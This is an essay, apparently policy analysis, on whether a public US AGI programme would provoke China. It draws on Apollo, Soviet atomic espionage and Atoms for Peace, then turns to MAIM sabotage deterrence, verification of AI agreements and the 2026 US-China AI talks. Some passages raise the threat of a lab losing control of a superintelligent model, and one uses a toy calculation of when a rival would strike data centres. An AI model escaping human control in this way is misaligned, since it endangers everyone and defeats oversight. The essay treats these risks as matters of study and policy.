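Apollo is a better test of whether a public goal starts a race than of whether a peaceful programme reassures anyone, because Kennedy presented it as a contest. The Soviet leadership did not commit to its own Moon landing until August 1964. In *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), the historian Asif Siddiqi writes that Soviet leaders were used to winning in space and at first did not take Kennedy's plan very seriously. Nikita Khrushchev cared more about missiles and worried about the cost. Siddiqi attributes the later commitment largely to Apollo's visible progress and to lobbying by Soviet designers, who warned that their country was losing its lead. In January 1964 an American Saturn I rocket had put a heavier load into orbit than any Soviet rocket had.

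Kennedy's speech did not prompt the Soviet Union to start a Moon-landing programme immediately, but it helped set the timetable for the later one, which aimed to land in 1967 or 1968, before his deadline. Keeping Apollo secret might have delayed the Soviet decision slightly, though the United States could hardly have hidden launches of such large rockets.

The United States responded to the Soviet Moon programme even though it was secret. US spy satellites photographed huge launch pads under construction in Kazakhstan, and NASA's administrator, James Webb, cited the rocket they were being built for when he defended the agency's budget. In 1968 the CIA reported that cosmonauts might fly around the Moon by the end of the year. That August NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 there in December, on only the third flight of the Saturn V. Historians disagree about how much the CIA's reports influenced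 this plan, because the lunar lander was late and the crew needed a mission that could fly without it.

### Kennedy's offer of a joint expedition

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy proposed to the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He had suggested this to Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but Khrushchev answered that cooperation in space would have to wait for disarmament, since the same rockets could carry spacecraft or warheads. Khrushchev's son Sergei later gave another reason, that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles and American engineers working with its rocket designers would have found out. Openness is harder for the weaker state because it may reveal that state's weakness to its rival.

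Sergei Khrushchev recalled that his father, Nikita, was ready to accept a joint landing by the autumn of 1963, but the Soviet government gave no official answer. On 12 November, ten days before Kennedy was assassinated, he told Webb to draw up plans for cooperation. Congress disliked the idea. Many members had voted for Apollo to beat the Soviet Union, and the appropriation they passed that December forbade NASA to spend money on a joint landing without Congress's consent. President Johnson soon let the matter drop, and Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964.

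The United States and the Soviet Union did not fly a joint mission until July 1975, when an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz after the race to the Moon was over. An American president who wins votes for an AGI programme by promising to beat China may have similar trouble turning it into a joint programme with China.

### What Stalin knew about the bomb

Most Americans first heard of the Manhattan Project when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, but Soviet intelligence had known about Allied work on a bomb since 1941, at first through agents in Britain. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, later independently passed on details of the plutonium bomb. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a weapon of unusual power, Stalin showed little interest.

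Stalin did not order a crash programme to build an atomic bomb until August 1945, after Hiroshima. The Soviet project had been small during the war, according to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), and Stalin seems not to have grasped the weapon's importance until the Americans used it. Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but it was the bomb's public use that made the project urgent.

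In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr suggested a middle course. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin that the Manhattan Project existed, without giving technical details, and to start talks on controlling the bomb before anyone had one. They refused, and agreed that officials should make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Holloway thinks Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb anyway. Stalin already knew about the project, so telling him would have given away little.

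### Atoms for Peace

The best historical test of sharing a dual-use technology began with Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. Congress changed the law in 1954 to let the United States share civilian nuclear technology. American officials then declassified a great deal of reactor research, trained foreign scientists and helped dozens of countries get research reactors. They also published methods for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

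The US Atoms for Peace plan did not reassure the Soviet Union at first. In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that reactors would spread material for bombs around the world. An adviser later had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was right. The Soviet Union then began offering reactors to its own allies, including China, and so the two powers came to compete in sharing nuclear technology.

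India later used a research reactor to make plutonium for a nuclear explosive, which was the kind of risk Molotov had warned about. Canada supplied the reactor, called CIRUS, which started in 1960, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not require international inspections. Indian engineers built a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel, using a method the Americans had declassified. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with that plutonium. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise.

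Civilian cooperation gave India the means for this test, but the motive came largely from China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb two years later.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann looked for the same pattern across many countries, using more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that had received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme or get a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. His analysis allowed for factors such as wealth, industry, alliances and military disputes. By his count, about four-fifths of the countries that started weapons programmes had received civilian help first. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk.

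That fraction alone proves little, because many countries received civilian help and never tried to build a bomb. Signing an agreement also doesn't mean that anyone delivered a reactor. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so the wish for weapons could partly explain the agreements. Statistical controls can only reduce that problem, because they can't measure secret intentions.

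Matthew Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), attributes proliferation to a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to get the bomb. He argues that such a programme attracts outside attention and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied agreements, so both could be partly right.

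An AGI programme that followed Kroenig would export finished services but withhold weights and training methods. Distillation would make that boundary harder to maintain than its nuclear equivalent. Miller's argument favours openness for a different reason. A country that depended on American AI would have more to lose by misusing it.

### Threats to sabotage a bid for superintelligence

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in March 2025 that a state trying to dominate the world through superintelligence would invite attack. Its rivals would be at its mercy if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control of the system, so rivals would have reason to stop the project either way. They could start by spying and secretly sabotaging training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally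 bomb data centres or power stations. Because each state would expect this response, the three argued, none would make the attempt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. The paper objects that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Semafor, *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence*, 2025). This objection is to the goal of dominance, so it would apply equally to a programme that Congress debated in public.

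MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than its proponents admit. RAND researchers have made a similar criticism. They told readers, according to Semafor, that states had struggled to learn how close their rivals were to a nuclear weapon, and that software would be harder to judge. They also doubted that an attacker could find a few central sites to destroy, because cloud computing lets developers spread the work. (This may be less true of the largest training runs, which still need enormous data centres.)

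Another RAND group, led by Iskander Rehman, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the state seeking total power is the aggressor and that its rivals would be defending themselves. That may be fair, but a government under attack would probably not agree and might retaliate.

Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM needs projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. RAND's fifth security level is meant to keep those governments out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A state that secured its weights against rival governments could therefore make a physical attack more likely.

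Two other RAND papers suggest ways to make an attack less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive one, an idea drawn from the way the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances between the rivals.

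### How a milestone could provoke a strike or a sprint

Public milestones could help rivals judge progress, but a sudden success might frighten them into a strike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China counts American domination as a loss of 100 and retaliation for a strike as a loss of 30, and thinks a strike would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing domination. If China sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States is about to dominate it, the expected benefit of striking is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15. That is less than 30, so China waits. If an American announcement then raises China's estimate from 30 to 70 per cent, the expected benefit rises to 35 and a strike looks worthwhile.

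If the data centres were spread out so that a strike had only a 30 per cent chance of working, the benefit would fall to 0.7 × 0.3 × 100, or 21. Assurances that persuaded China it would lose only 60 instead of 100 would do the same. These are roughly the remedies that Frelinger and Mueller and Mazarr have in mind. Leaders do not calculate this precisely, but the example shows why the same announcement might be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

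A rival that thought it could catch up would be more likely to speed up its own programme than to attack its competitor's. In a mathematical model built by RAND, a state decides whether to speed up by weighing the advantage of being first against the risks of AGI. Publishing a safety failure could slow both sides by making those risks seem larger, while publishing a breakthrough would probably speed both up.

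Keeping a milestone in an AGI programme secret would not remove the danger, because rivals would then judge the programme's progress from guesses and leaks. A rival that overestimated that progress, as Americans overestimated Soviet missiles in 1960, might attack or rush its own programme when it had no need to.

### Checking an agreement without giving away secrets

Rivals that agreed to limit AI would need to check that nobody was cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten ways to do this, with an example of how a government might evade each one. Most countries that accept such checks will have to reveal some information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who enter a data centre to count its chips could also learn about its hardware, weaknesses and security systems.

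The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think a main reason arms control so often fails is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose a country's defences. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory to AI. Inspections need to be more intrusive when military and civilian uses look alike, and they reveal more when the technology is built into the armed forces. AI has both problems, so the paper predicts that arms control for AI in general will fail. It gives a limit on superintelligence alone a better chance, because a state could keep the computers that train the largest models separate from those its armed forces use.

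Nuclear negotiators have faced the same problem, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers the two cases similar enough to learn from. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to ban all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year of suspicious underground tremors, but the Soviet Union, which feared spying, would accept no more than three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Later treaties allowed more access. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors could count a missile's warheads while covers hid their design.

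Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. An inspector would need to confirm the size of an AI training run without copying the model or learning how its developers trained it. Both sides would have to accept the inspection equipment, and each would suspect the other of designing it to spy.

A public programme would be easier to inspect in one respect. If Congress had published its sites and total budget, inspectors could compare them with what they found. A government that denied having a programme could not invite anyone to inspect it. Publishing these details would not rule out a second, secret programme, which is what a rival would fear most.

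### The US-China talks of late 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments described nearly the same agreement, but the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council called them an "AI" dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

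*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange is close to the kind of openness an AGI programme could most safely offer a rival, though some tests reveal how to use a model for attack. Six days after Bessent's statement, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips.

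Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the American companies' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported more general words from Xi, who wanted the countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

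Trump and Xi's understanding that humans will stay in charge of military AI is broad but weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House put in writing. The military AI promise is hard to test because it is unwritten and concerns how commanders make decisions inside their own headquarters.

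The talks also barely address building AGI. The two governments are still competing, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

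### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be records of how Chinese leaders interpret American plans. The sabotage argument fails unless they expect superintelligence to decide who dominates the world, and if they do expect this, calling an American programme peaceful science is unlikely to reassure them. Historians learned much of what they know about Soviet decisions about going to the Moon only after the Soviet Union became more open in the late 1980s, so governments will probably have to act without such records.

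China's behaviour could provide some evidence sooner. Researchers could check whether its spending on data centres and chips jumps after public American announcements, such as the launch of the Genesis Mission, or after American companies release new models. Jumps only after announcements would suggest that public goals provoke a race, while jumps only after releases would suggest that China responds to what American companies can do, as the Soviet Union responded to the Saturn rocket. Announcements and releases often come close together, and export controls change what China can buy, so one or two jumps would not be enough evidence.

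The incident channel would test a rival's response more directly. If an American laboratory lost control of a model and Washington told Beijing within hours, China might help contain the model, or it might use the warning to attack the laboratory while its staff were busy. Governments could also try a small exchange of inspections, with each side letting the other count the chips in one civilian data centre. Security staff could then check what else the visitors had learned.
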